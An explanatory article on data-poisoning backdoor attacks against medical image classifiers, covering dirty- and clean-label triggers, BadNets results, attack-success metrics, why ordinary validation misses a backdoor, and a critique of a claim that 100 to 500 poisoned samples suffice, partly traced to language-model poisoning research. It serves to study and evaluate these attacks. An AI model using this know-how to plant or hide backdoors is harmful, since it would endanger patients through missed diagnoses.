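# How small numbers of poisoned training samples can compromise medical image classifiers

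## How training data can plant a targeted failure in an image classifier

A medical image classifier is a program that labels scans, for example as "pneumonia" or "normal". Developers give it scans that are already labeled, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match those labels. In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training images so that the trained classifier fails in a way the attacker chose. One form of poisoning, the backdoor, leaves the classifier accurate on ordinary scans but makes it misread scans that carry a chosen mark. A widely repeated claim is that 100 to 500 poisoned images are enough to create a backdoor, however large the dataset.

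### From pixels to a label

The classifier is usually a convolutional neural network. Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues described this design in *Convolutional neural networks* (2018) as dominant in various computer vision tasks and of growing interest to radiology. The network receives a greyscale X-ray as a grid of brightness values. Its first layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of adjustable numbers called weights. The network slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights at each position by the brightness values underneath, and adds up the products. The sums form a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. A filter keeps the same weights at every position. *COVID-19 Pneumonia Detection Using Optimized Deep Learning Techniques* explains that this reduces the number of parameters. It also lets one filter detect the same small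 pattern in the middle of a lung or in the corner of the film.

Later layers filter the feature maps again, combining simple features such as lines into shapes. The last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function rescales these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

At the start of training the weights are random and the labels worthless. For each training image the procedure computes a loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from the label on file. With the common cross-entropy loss, an X-ray filed as "pneumonia" contributes about 0.1 if the network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the network gives it 0.1. The aim is to find weights that make the average loss small over the whole training set, which *From radiomics to transformers in pancreatic cancer detection and prognosis*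 gives in its standard form:

R(θ) = (1/N) · Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, xᵢ for a training image, yᵢ for its label, f for the network, L for the loss on one image and N for the number of images. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The training procedure then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step uses a small random batch of images, because using the whole dataset for each step would be slow. One pass through all the batches is an epoch. A set of 10,000 X-rays in batches of 128 gives 79 steps per epoch, and training may run for 200 epochs.

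Poisoning exploits two gaps in this training procedure. First, the procedure does not check whether a pattern has medical meaning. A shadow in the lung and a letter printed at the edge of the film are both brightness values, and either will come to influence the output if that lowers the loss. Second, the procedure treats every label as correct.

Developers can train a network from scratch, starting from random weights, or fine-tune an existing one. Fine-tuning is common in medicine, where large labelled datasets are scarce. *Developments in Deep Learning Artificial Neural Network Techniques for Medical Image Analysis* describes how developers copy the weights of a network trained on millions of images from other domains and continue training on medical ones. They often freeze some layers and update only the rest, so poisoned images can alter only part of the network.

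An attack's success rate can depend heavily on how the victim trains the model, so it is hard to interpret without that information. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) compared attacks on classifiers of small everyday photographs, with 1% of the training images poisoned. One attack, designed to get a single chosen photograph misclassified, succeeded in 85% of trials when the victim fine-tuned a frozen network that the attacker also had. It succeeded in 8.5% when the attacker had only a different network, and in about 2% when the victim trained from scratch.

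### Lower accuracy, one misread image, or a backdoor

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, uses much the same division in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, lowers accuracy across the board. A crude attack on a pneumonia classifier would swap the labels on a great many X-rays. Such attacks are poorly suited to a small number of images because changing predictions on a good fraction of all inputs requires substantial changes to the model (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*). *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) reports that existing attacks of this kind on deep networks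 often fail when they work through the training data alone. Ordinary performance monitoring would also expose a successful attack, since it picks up large drops in accuracy.

Targeted poisoning aims to make a classifier fail on one image or a handful. An attacker might want the classifier to label one patient's X-ray as normal but classify everyone else's correctly. The attacker manipulates only the training set and leaves that patient's X-ray untouched. Such attacks tend to be brittle because the attacker tunes the poisoned images to that exact image. When Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created one method's original set-up, the attack succeeded in 92% of trials, but the rate fell to 7% when they mirrored the target image left to right.

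A backdoor is a learned rule that applies to any image with the right mark, including images the attacker has never seen. Some writers, including Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, count backdoors as targeted attacks because the attacker chooses the outcome. In practice, backdoors differ from ordinary targeted attacks because the attacker must both poison the training set and later put the mark on the scan to be misread.

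### A backdoor in a pneumonia classifier

Suppose a group of hospitals trains a classifier to sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "normal", and an attacker gets some images with a small bright square in one corner into the training set. The square is the trigger, and "normal" is the target label, the answer the attacker wants whenever the square is present. If the attack works, the classifier still recognises pneumonia in an unmarked X-ray but labels the same X-ray "normal" when the square is added.

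In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned images are X-rays that show pneumonia but have the square added and carry the label "normal". Each produces a high loss at first, because the shadow in the lung pushes the output towards "pneumonia". If the network lowered that loss by changing how it responds to the shadow, it would misclassify thousands of clean X-rays. The square is the only visible feature that the poisoned images share and the clean ones lack, so weights that tie it to "normal" lower the loss on all the poisoned images at once and barely raise it on the others.

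In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the square to X-rays of healthy lungs and leaves the correct label, "normal", in place, so a radiologist who checked the labels would find no mistake. The network can still learn to associate the square with "normal", and may then apply this association to a marked X-ray that shows pneumonia. The association is weaker, though, because the network can already predict the label from the healthy lungs, so using the square does little to reduce the loss. This fits NIST's observation that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, although they assume a more realistic attacker. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some published attacks described as clean-label visibly distorted the images, including one of a cat that was no longer recognisable.

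In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) established backdoors in image classifiers with a dirty-label attack. They trained a standard network to read handwritten digits and added to its training data copies of some digits with a bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a false label. On unmarked digits, the network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without these copies, which was 99.5% accurate. It gave marked digits the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

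The researchers then examined the trained network and found that some first-layer filters appeared to have become dedicated detectors of the trigger. In a second experiment, with traffic signs, they found no such filters, but groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was in the picture. They attribute this difference to the many sizes and angles at which signs and the trigger stickers appear, which lead the network to build its detector over several layers. They did not change the architecture in either experiment, so an ordinary network had enough capacity to learn the extra rule.

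The digit images made this easy. The researchers had checked that the bottom right corner was always dark in the originals, so a bright pixel there appeared only in the altered images. Chest X-rays are less uniform, and their edges often carry letters and side markers.

### What the attacker controls

The attacker assumed here can insert or alter some of the training images and, in a dirty-label attack, also set their labels. The attacker can also ensure that the mark is on a scan when the classifier processes it. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both training and test data. The attacker has no access to anything else, including the code, the network design, the training run, the remaining images, and the test set the developers use to check the result.

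In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) describe this threat model for chest X-rays. Their attacker adds marked and labelled images to the database before training begins, and doesn't need to know the number of epochs, the training settings, or how the developers will preprocess the images. They suggest that insurers, practitioners whose payments depend on diagnoses, and companies seeking approval for a drug or device could have a motive. The user is unaware of the attack and accepts the classifier if it scores well enough on an independent test set.

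That acceptance check misses the attack because the test set contains no marked images. It measures clean accuracy (how often the classifier is right on ordinary scans) but not the attack success rate (how often the mark produces the target label), and the two can both be high. Nwadike and colleagues put the mark on 40% of their training images, however, so the study doesn't show whether a small number of poisoned samples would work.

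Much of the early research assumed a stronger attacker. In *BadNets*, the victim outsources all training to a firm, and that firm is the attacker. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and batch size to get training on the poisoned data to converge. Someone who only contributes images to a hospital dataset cannot change these settings, so results obtained with control of training may overstate what that person could do.

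A contributor can use a fixed mark, such as the bright square, without knowing anything about the network, whereas attacks that tune each poisoned image usually start from a copy of the network or a stand-in for it. Cinà and colleagues write that simple triggers take less computation but may work less well and be easier to detect.

### Count or share

The poison count, m, is the number of poisoned images in a training set. The poisoning rate, m/N, is their share of all N images in the set, including the poisoned ones. For a given dataset size, either number can be calculated from the other, but the same count is a lower rate in a larger dataset.

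| Dataset size (N) | Poisoning rate with m = 250 | Poisoned images in an average batch of 128 | Poison count needed for a rate of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 3.2 | 250 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 0.32 | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 0.032 | 25,000 |

The literature has mostly reported poisoning as a share of the training set, which can obscure how many images were poisoned. Cinà and colleagues class an attack as using a small amount of poison if it affects no more than 10% of the training set, which could mean 100,000 images in a dataset of a million. Another survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), credits *BadNets* with showing that a small number of poisoned samples can implant a backdoor. But in that paper, Gu and colleagues reported success on digits when the poisoned share was "only 10%", which is thousands of images in a training set of some 60,000.

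The formula for the average loss is one reason to measure poisoning as a share of the dataset. Poisoned images have a weight of m/N in the average, so 250 of them have a hundredth of the influence in a dataset of a million images that they have in one of 10,000. But over 200 epochs the network processes a poisoned image 50,000 times, whatever the size of the dataset. In the larger dataset the poisoned images are more spread out, with about one in every 31 batches. The formula alone does not show whether a weak influence, repeated that often, produces a working backdoor.

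Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the usual measure, the percentage of training images that are poisoned, by holding it at 1% and varying the size of the dataset, so that the number of poisoned images changed in proportion. Attack success changed even though the percentage did not, with no consistent trend across the attacks, and they concluded that the percentage is not a useful basis for comparison. This is evidence against relying on the percentage alone. It does not show that the number of poisoned images is the right measure, because that number and the dataset size changed together, and because the attacks were elaborate ones that tune each poisoned image, some without using any trigger.

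Whether a backdoor takes hold may depend on the number of poisoned images or on their share of the training set. For example, an attacker might need 250 poisoned images in a training set of 10,000 X-rays. If hospitals pool their data and the set grows to a million, the attacker would need 25,000 images if the share matters, but still only 250 if the number does. In the second case, anyone looking for the poisoned images would have to find one in 4,000 instead of one in 40.

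## Measuring attack success against clean accuracy

Anyone who claims that 250 poisoned images are enough has to say what they are enough for. Backdoor studies usually answer with clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR), which researchers calculate as follows:

Clean accuracy = (unmarked test images that the model classifies correctly) / (all unmarked test images)

ASR = (marked images from non-target classes that receive the target label) / (all marked images from non-target classes)

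In the pneumonia example, the target label is "normal", so only X-rays that show pneumonia count toward the ASR. The model should classify a healthy X-ray as "normal" with or without the bright square, so that X-ray gives no information about the square's effect.

A high attack success rate (ASR) means little without clean accuracy, because a broken program that labels every image "normal" can have an ASR of 100% and contain no backdoor. Clean accuracy alone doesn't show whether an attack worked. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, tested ten backdoor attacks on sets of everyday photographs. On one set, two of the attacked models had the same clean accuracy, 88.3%, slightly above the 87.7% of a model trained without poison. The attack had succeeded in one, with an ASR of 100%, and failed in the other, with an ASR of 1%.

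Many papers report ASR without clean accuracy. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors. Among those from AI conferences, about 65% reported ASR and 48% reported clean accuracy; among those from security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%. Clean accuracy matters because a defence can lower ASR by ruining the classifier. In their own experiments, some defences stopped a difficult clean-label attack only by cutting clean accuracy below 10%. Even without a defence, ASR can be low because the classifier is weak. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect network intrusions, attributes one low rate to this rather than to resistance to the attack.

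### A worked example with a control

The two rates together don't show how many errors the classifier would have made without the poison. Measuring those errors requires a control model with the same design and settings, trained on unpoisoned data. The example below uses invented numbers, with a test set of 200 X-rays that show pneumonia and 800 normal ones.

| Test | Unpoisoned model | Backdoored model |
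|---|---|---|
| Unmarked X-rays classified correctly | 890 of 1,000 (89.0%) | 888 of 1,000 (88.8%) |
| Marked pneumonia X-rays labelled "normal" | 34 of 200 (17%) | 184 of 200 (92%) |

The backdoored model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 92%. But the unpoisoned model, trained on images without the square, also labels 17% of the marked pneumonia X-rays "normal", so the backdoor accounts for the other 75 percentage points.

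Suppose a researcher mistakenly marks and counts the 800 normal X-rays as well, and the backdoored model labels 790 of them "normal". The measured success rate would then be 974 out of 1,000, or 97.4%. The error grows with the share of normal X-rays. If 990 of the 1,000 were normal and the model recognised them equally well, an attack that never worked would still score about 98%.

A stricter ASR removes some of the ordinary errors. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) includes only inputs that the backdoored model classified correctly without the trigger. In the invented example, the backdoored model might miss 30 of the 200 pneumonia X-rays without the square. If it still labels those 30 "normal" with the square, the trigger has changed the answer on 154 of the other 170, or 90.6%. The control is still necessary because a trigger can disturb a model that has no backdoor. For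 example, a patch large enough to cover the infected part of the lung would make almost any classifier miss the pneumonia.

Testing an unpoisoned model on the same triggered inputs can change the assessment of an attack. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, studied text classifiers and attacks whose trigger is a style of writing, such as poetry. The poisoned models had attack success rates of about 90% to 98%, but unpoisoned models gave the target label to 79% to 91% of the same sentences. In one case, poisoning raised the rate by only 1.4 percentage points, from 88.6% to 90.0%. The rates for unpoisoned models were high partly because rewriting a sentence sometimes changed its meaning and made the target label correct. When the trigger was an inserted word or two, unpoisoned models gave the target label to only 8% to 9% of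 sentences, compared with 100% for poisoned models.

Small marks on an image should behave more like the inserted words, but some image triggers do not. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) reports triggers with attack success rates of up to 45.65% on a clean model and up to 98.98% after poisoning.

Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the backdoored and unpoisoned models' ASRs. Readers still need both figures, because if the unpoisoned model's ASR is already 90%, even a perfect backdoor can add only 10 points. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) calls the unpoisoned model's ASR "ASR-Baseline". An early study, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), also uses another control, testing the backdoored model on images with the wrong trigger. An effective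 attack should score 0% on these images. A high score would mean that the model responds to odd marks in general.

Medical studies do not always include a control that measures the attack success rate (ASR) on an unpoisoned model. In *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023) poisoned a classifier of COVID-19 X-rays in 11 ways. They report an average clean accuracy of 93.37%, against 94.03% for an unpoisoned baseline, and ASRs above 95%, but their main text gives no ASR for the baseline. The baseline's ASR is probably low for their fixed patches, which cover at most 4% of the image. The omission matters more for their "dynamic" triggers, which might mislead an unpoisoned model too because they were computed from the baseline model's gradients to raise its loss. Sun and colleagues found a higher ASR with dynamic triggers and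 concluded that these work better for poisoning, but without the control it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the poison.

### Why ordinary validation misses a backdoor

The developers' test set normally contains no marked images, but even a few would change the result very little. Let A be the backdoored model's accuracy when no test image carries the trigger, and suppose that someone now adds the trigger to a share q of the images. The model's answers on the unmarked images stay the same. At worst, every marked image goes from right to wrong, so

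accuracy with marked images ≥ A − q

If none of the test images carry the square (q = 0), the developers measure only the clean accuracy A, which is 88.8% in the invented example and practically the same as the 89.0% of an unpoisoned model. If 5 of the 1,000 test images carry the square, accuracy can fall by at most half a percentage point, to 88.3%.

The limit is looser for measures with a smaller denominator. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that the classifier detects. If the same 5 marked images all show pneumonia, they are 5 of the 200 diseased images, and sensitivity can fall by 2.5 points. Developers who do not suspect a trigger would still have little reason to investigate such a small change.

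### Rare diseases, several findings and patient groups

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier detects rare diseases. The COVID-19 dataset that Sun and colleagues used has 21,165 X-rays, of which 1,345 show viral pneumonia. A classifier that missed all of those and made no other mistake would be 93.6% accurate, almost the same as their baseline. An attack that damaged the detection of viral pneumonia on unmarked scans could therefore pass a test of overall accuracy. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) adds a third measure, clean accuracy within the target class alone. Tests of medical classifiers need the same check for the disease that the attacker wants the classifier to miss.

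The definition of ASR also has to change when one image can show several diseases. Nwadike and colleagues worked with chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases, and their attacker wanted the classifier to report one chosen disease and no others. Among images with the trigger but without the chosen disease, they counted those for which the model gave that disease a probability above a threshold. This ASR does not measure whether the other 13 answers changed. For tasks with several labels, *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* counts a success only when the whole set of answers matches the attacker's. If a trigger set each of 14 answers as intended 98% of the time, independently of the rest, the ASR would be 98% for one disease and about 75% for an exact match.

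To cover all the diseases at once, Nwadike and colleagues used AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. A value of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 is a perfect ranking. They pooled the scores for all 14 diseases and calculated AUROC in three ways:

- unmarked images against their true labels, which plays the part of clean accuracy;
- marked images against the attacker's labels, where a high value means that the attack worked;
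- marked images against their true labels, where a low value means that the attack worked.

AUROC on an ordinary test set stayed at about 0.85 when marked images made up 0.1% of it and dropped to 0.76 only when they made up 10%.

AUROC alone can miss a completely successful attack because it depends only on the order of the scores, while a hospital that acts on a classifier's output needs a fixed threshold. For example, if a trigger lowers the pneumonia score of every image by the same amount and all the test images carry it, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but every pneumonia case may now fall below the threshold.

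ASR has the opposite weakness because it depends on the threshold. In Nwadike and colleagues' clean-data control, ASR averaged 57% at a threshold of 0.6 and 27% at 0.9, and it varied widely between their four models. To avoid choosing a threshold that favors their results, researchers can fix it on clean images before they test marked ones, and apply the same rule to the unpoisoned model.

Averages can also hide harm to one group of patients. Suppose 40 of the 200 pneumonia X-rays in the invented test set come from portable machines in intensive care, and these machines print a small bright symbol that resembles the trigger. The unpoisoned model detects 34 of the 40 and the backdoored model only 26, so sensitivity in this group falls from 85% to 65%. Six extra correct answers elsewhere would reduce the overall difference to two images, as in the table, and the drop would show up only if the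 group were counted separately.

### Chance in the test images and in the training

A different set of 200 pneumonia X-rays would give a somewhat different ASR. The standard error estimates how much a rate p, measured on n images, varies for this reason:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

An attack success rate of 92% on 200 images has a standard error of 1.9 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 88% to 96%. The unpoisoned model's rate of 17% has a standard error of 2.7 points. If the two errors are independent, the 75-point difference has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so chance cannot explain it. The clean accuracies, 88.8% and 89.0%, each have a standard error of one point. They differ by only two images, which is too few to show that poisoning reduced clean accuracy.

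The formula assumes that the images are independent, but medical images often are not. The dataset that Nwadike and colleagues used has 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, an average of 3.6 per patient. Scans of the same person resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

Training adds a separate source of variation. Two runs on the same poisoned data start from different random weights and take the images in a different order, so the model may learn the backdoor in one run but not in the other. Tajalli and colleagues trained models on one dataset of small photographs with five random seeds, the numbers that fix these random choices. For three attacks, ASR varied by less than half a percentage point. For a fourth, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. With 9,000 test images outside the target class, the standard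 error of an ASR near 98.5% is only about 0.1 points, so reporting that error after a single run of the fourth attack would have badly overstated the result's precision.

Those runs used a poisoning rate of 5%, or 2,500 images. Tajalli and colleagues also repeated one attack at 0.3%, or 150 images, which is within the claimed range of 100 to 500. Over 15 runs with three different target classes, ASR was at least 80% in 13 and never below 71.5%. The run in their main results had an ASR of 92.2%. The attack worked every time, but a single run could have overestimated or underestimated its ASR by about 20 points.

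Reducing this variation takes more trained models, not more test images. If the models' ASRs have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of five models still has a standard error of nearly 7. *When Does Trust Help?* reports a large, statistically significant gap with three seeds that vanished with six. The choice of epoch also matters. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), which concerns models that several organisations train jointly, found that an attack may do well in one epoch and fail in the next. In the chest X-ray study, average ASR for one trigger at the 0.9 threshold was 99.8% in the best epoch and 67% in the worst. The attacker assumed here cannot choose the epoch, so reporting the best one overstates the threat.

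Small numbers of trials are a particular problem for attacks on a single image, because each newly trained model yields only one success or failure. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that earlier papers used 10, 30 or 50 trials. At a true success rate of 50%, these give standard errors of 16, 9 and 7 percentage points. They used 100 trials, which reduces the standard error to 5 points. The standard error formula is also unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. For example, ten successes in ten trials would give a standard error of zero. When they had fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, they therefore calculated the error as if the rate were 50%, the most cautious assumption.

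The choice of classes can distort a result in either direction. Two of the attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created came from papers that had relied largely or wholly on one pair of classes, such as frogs and airplanes. The attacks succeeded in 92% and 88% of trials with random pairs, but in 80% and 83% with the original pairs, so the hand-picked classes made both attacks look weaker. The 12-point gap is about two and a half standard errors and probably real, but the 5-point gap is only about one standard error and could be chance. For a medical classifier, an ASR for turning "pneumonia" into "normal" also applies only to that pair, and turning "viral pneumonia" into "lung opacity" might be easier or harder.

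## Where the figure of 100 to 500 samples comes from

The figure of 100 to 500 poisoned samples comes from a threat analysis, a study that works out what an attacker could do to a system. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2025) released it in November 2025 as a preprint titled *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures*. The Journal of Medical Internet Research published a revised version in January 2026, titled *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026). The researchers ran no experiments. They selected 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025, compiled a table of attack figures, and constructed eight hypothetical attacks on hospital systems, including an X-ray classifier and a program that allocates donor organs. They also proposed a defence that monitors disagreement between several models.

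Both abstracts claim that 100 to 500 samples are enough to compromise a health care AI system and that the size of the dataset makes no difference. A single successful attack with 300 images would support the first claim, at least for that dataset. The second claim requires attacks on datasets of different sizes, with evidence that the number of poisoned samples needed stays the same.

### The row for convolutional networks

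The journal version's table has three rows for language models, two for image models and one for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error. The row for convolutional networks lists 100 to 500 poisoned samples, a success rate (roughly the same as ASR) of 70% to 95%, and training sets of 10,000 to 1 million images. The minimum of 60% in the abstract comes from the language-model rows, since the image rows start at 65%.

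The row does not show which count goes with which dataset size, so an attack on either 10,000 or a million images might have used 100 poisoned ones or 500. In the accompanying text, Abtahi writes more specifically that a convolutional network requires about 200 to 400 poisoned samples whether it is trained on 10,000 images or 1 million. If an experiment had found this, it would be direct evidence that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training data.

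In the preprint, Abtahi and colleagues wrote that published demonstrations had shown backdoors in radiology and pathology networks with 100 to 500 images, at either dataset size. In the matching passage of the journal version, they wrote only of "a small number of poisoned samples", but both versions include the sentence about 200 to 400 samples.

The journal version also adds a column for the conditions of the underlying studies. The convolutional row lists variants of CIFAR and ImageNet, two standard collections of everyday photographs, and "some medical imaging datasets". No other row lists medical data. The table's "application domain" column, with entries such as "clinical decision support", therefore mostly describes where hospitals might use a type of model rather than what the researchers attacked.

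### What BadNets tested

Both versions cite only *BadNets* for the sentence about 200 to 400 samples. For the table row, they cite *BadNets* and supplementary references. The preprint assigns three supplementary references to that row.

*BadNets* exists in two versions, a 2017 preprint and a longer 2019 article that adds Kang Liu as an author. The reference in the 2025 preprint combines the title of one with the publication details of the other, so both need checking. Neither version compares 10,000 images with 1 million or includes any medical images.

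The experiment on handwritten digits bears most directly on how much poisoned data is needed. Gu and colleagues used two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of pixels. With the single pixel, they tested all 90 ways of making the classifier mistake one digit for another. They also tested an attack in which the trigger made the classifier read every digit as the next one up, and it worked on more than 99% of digits with the trigger.

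They then varied the poisoned share of the training data from 10% to 33% and 50%. A larger share made the trigger more reliable but caused more errors on unmarked digits. They reported success at "only 10%", the lowest share they tried, but that is about 6,000 images, 12 times the 500 at the top of the claimed range. Because the dataset stayed the same size, the number of poisoned images rose with their share, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

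The second experiment used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs, which a network had to sort into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The backdoored networks labelled 90.3% to 94.2% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They do not state how many training images they poisoned. If they poisoned 10% again, that was about 860 images.

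Poisoning sometimes lowered accuracy on clean images in this experiment. With the bomb trigger, average accuracy on unmarked signs was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned network, and accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A developer who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop for speed-limit signs.

In the third experiment, a user downloads the backdoored American network and retrains its final layers on unpoisoned photographs of Swedish signs. The resulting network correctly classified 74.9% of unmarked signs and 61.6% of marked ones. The control, which started from an unpoisoned American network, scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the backdoor had partly survived the retraining. Gu and colleagues strengthened it by multiplying the weights that feed the trigger-detecting neurons by 20, which cut accuracy to 45.1% on marked signs and 68.3% on unmarked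 ones. This matters to hospitals that fine-tune downloaded networks, but the attacker in this case supplies the network and can edit its weights, which someone who only contributes scans cannot do.

The table below compares these experiments with the row that cites them.

| | Abtahi's row for convolutional networks | Experiments by Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | ResNet and DenseNet | A small digit classifier; Faster R-CNN, which finds and labels signs |
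| Images | CIFAR and ImageNet variants, some medical datasets | Handwritten digits; traffic signs |
| Size of dataset | 10,000 to 1 million | About 60,000 digits; 8,612 American signs |
| Amount of poison | 100 to 500 images | 10%, 33% and 50% of the digits; not stated for signs |
| Success rate | 70% to 95% | Above 99% for digits; 90.3% to 94.2% for marked stop signs |

*BadNets* cannot be the source of the row's networks, image collections or range of dataset sizes. Those details most likely come from the supplementary references. The sentence about 200 to 400 samples cites only one source, which does not support it.

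### The part that comes from language models

The idea that dataset size makes no difference has a clearer origin. In the introduction to the journal version, Abtahi attributes it to a 2025 paper by Souly, Rando and colleagues, whose title states that poisoning attacks on large language models need a near-constant number of poison samples. In the preprint, Abtahi and colleagues credit "recent research from October 2025" on poisoned documents and cite a page about language models by the AI company Anthropic. They also credit "LLM poisoning studies" beneath a diagram that gives 100 to 500 samples as the minimum for an attack.

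Documents thus became "samples", a term that was then applied to X-rays as well. A finding about language models is a good reason to look for the same pattern in image classifiers, but an experiment on classifiers is still needed, because a classifier learns a different task from a different kind of data, and its trigger is a visual mark instead of a string of text.

In further support, Abtahi makes the theoretical argument that a network sees each poisoned sample repeatedly during training, however much clean data surrounds it. Abtahi also cites the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues as showing that percentages are a flawed measure of poisoning. The benchmark casts doubt on percentages, but it does not show that a fixed number of poisoned samples works at every dataset size.

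### The radiology scenario

In the scenario closest to the pneumonia example, someone with access to a hospital's image archive adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a training set of a million. The retrained classifier then misses pneumonia in patients from particular demographic groups. Because these errors resemble known health disparities, Abtahi expects them to go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months.

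The journal version, unlike the preprint, rates the confidence behind each scenario. "High" means direct support from empirical studies relevant to health care, "medium" means support from analogous studies in related fields, and "low" means extrapolation with significant uncertainty. It rates the radiology scenario medium, based on an analysis of hospital workflow, a 2018 paper on "trojaning" neural networks, and *BadNets*. It rates four other scenarios medium and three low. None is rated high, which fits poorly with the introduction's statement that security studies have shown backdoors in "health care AI systems".

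Abtahi explains that the detection times are based on expert judgment rather than measurement, as are the scenarios' success rates and projected harm to patients. In a footnote to one scenario in the preprint, Abtahi and colleagues also note that no direct measurement was available. Other passages are worded less carefully. The preprint's introduction calls the range of 6 to 12 months "observed", and a summary in the journal version includes it in a sentence about what "empirical findings demonstrate".

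The scenario also goes beyond the evidence from *BadNets* in a way that the rating does not reflect. In the digit experiment, no clean image contained the trigger, so nothing in the training data contradicted the false labels. The radiology scenario describes no added mark, and the classifier's errors depend on which group the patient belongs to. If the targeted group made up 10% of the million images, about 100,000 correctly labelled images would show the same characteristics as the 250 poisoned ones. Training would then push the network much more strongly towards the correct answers for that group than towards the false ones. An attacker could avoid this problem by adding a mark to the poisoned images, but would then have to put the mark on patients' scans later.

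Abtahi and colleagues are probably too pessimistic about detection in a related example, where 50 hospitals pool a million images and 250 poisoned ones come from a single hospital. They call the poisoned images "entirely invisible" to statistical checks because they are 0.025% of the total. But by the researchers' own figures they are 1.25% of that hospital's images, so checking each hospital's images separately would give a better chance of finding them.

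### What a synthesis can establish

A synthesis of published attacks can show that backdoors work on many kinds of model, and this one also identifies hospital staff who could add images to a training set. Abtahi acknowledges some of its limits. The researchers did not attack a working health care system, the feasibility of an attack may vary with local security, and including only studies in English may have biased the selection.

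The selection is also biased toward successful attacks, because Abtahi gave priority to studies that reported reproducible attacks with quantitative results. That is a sensible way to find out what attackers can do, but it leaves out the failed attacks needed to find the minimum number of poisoned images. If an attack works with 400 images, then 400 are enough in that setting, but the claim that a network "requires" 200 to 400 also needs evidence that smaller numbers fail.

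Failed attacks are as important as successful ones for deciding whether the number of poisoned images matters or their share of the dataset. Suppose a study found that 500 poisoned images create a backdoor in a dataset of a million. The attack could still depend on share, if the necessary share is very low. At 0.05%, an attacker would need 500 images in a million and only 5 in 10,000. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that 5 images fail in the smaller dataset. Both tests would need the same trigger, network and training settings, which all differ between separate studies.

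The claim could still be true even though its citation is weak. Gu and colleagues poisoned 10% of their training set and got error rates of only about 1% or less on marked digits, so a much smaller amount might also have worked, but they did not try one. Tajalli and colleagues repeated an attack with 150 poisoned images and it worked in every run, so a few hundred images can be enough in at least one setting. But that test used a single training set size, 50,000 images, so it cannot show whether 150 would still be enough among a million.

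## Why a few hundred samples can be enough: the theory

A dataset of a million X-rays may be only slightly harder to poison than one of 10,000. The additional 990,000 images don't contain the trigger, so they may do little to weaken the backdoor.

A network can contain a detector that outputs 1 when the bright square is in the corner and 0 when it is not, with a weight linking this detector to the "normal" score. The gradient for this weight is proportional to the detector's output, so it is 0 on an unmarked X-ray. Clean images therefore neither strengthen nor weaken the link between the square and "normal", whether there are 10,000 of them or a million. Only the poisoned images change the weight, and they all move it in the same direction.

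The argument fails if clean images also carry the mark. Suppose that 1% of the training images are correctly labelled pneumonia X-rays on which a scanner left a similar square. If the network cannot tell these from the 250 poisoned ones, it minimises its loss by giving "normal" a probability equal to the poisoned share of all marked pneumonia X-rays. In a dataset of 10,000 images, 100 are correctly labelled X-rays with the square, so the probability is 250/350, or 71%. In a dataset of a million, there are 10,000 of them, and the probability falls to 250/10,250, or 2.4%. A fixed number of poisoned images can therefore work at any dataset size only if the trigger is absent from ordinary hospital images.

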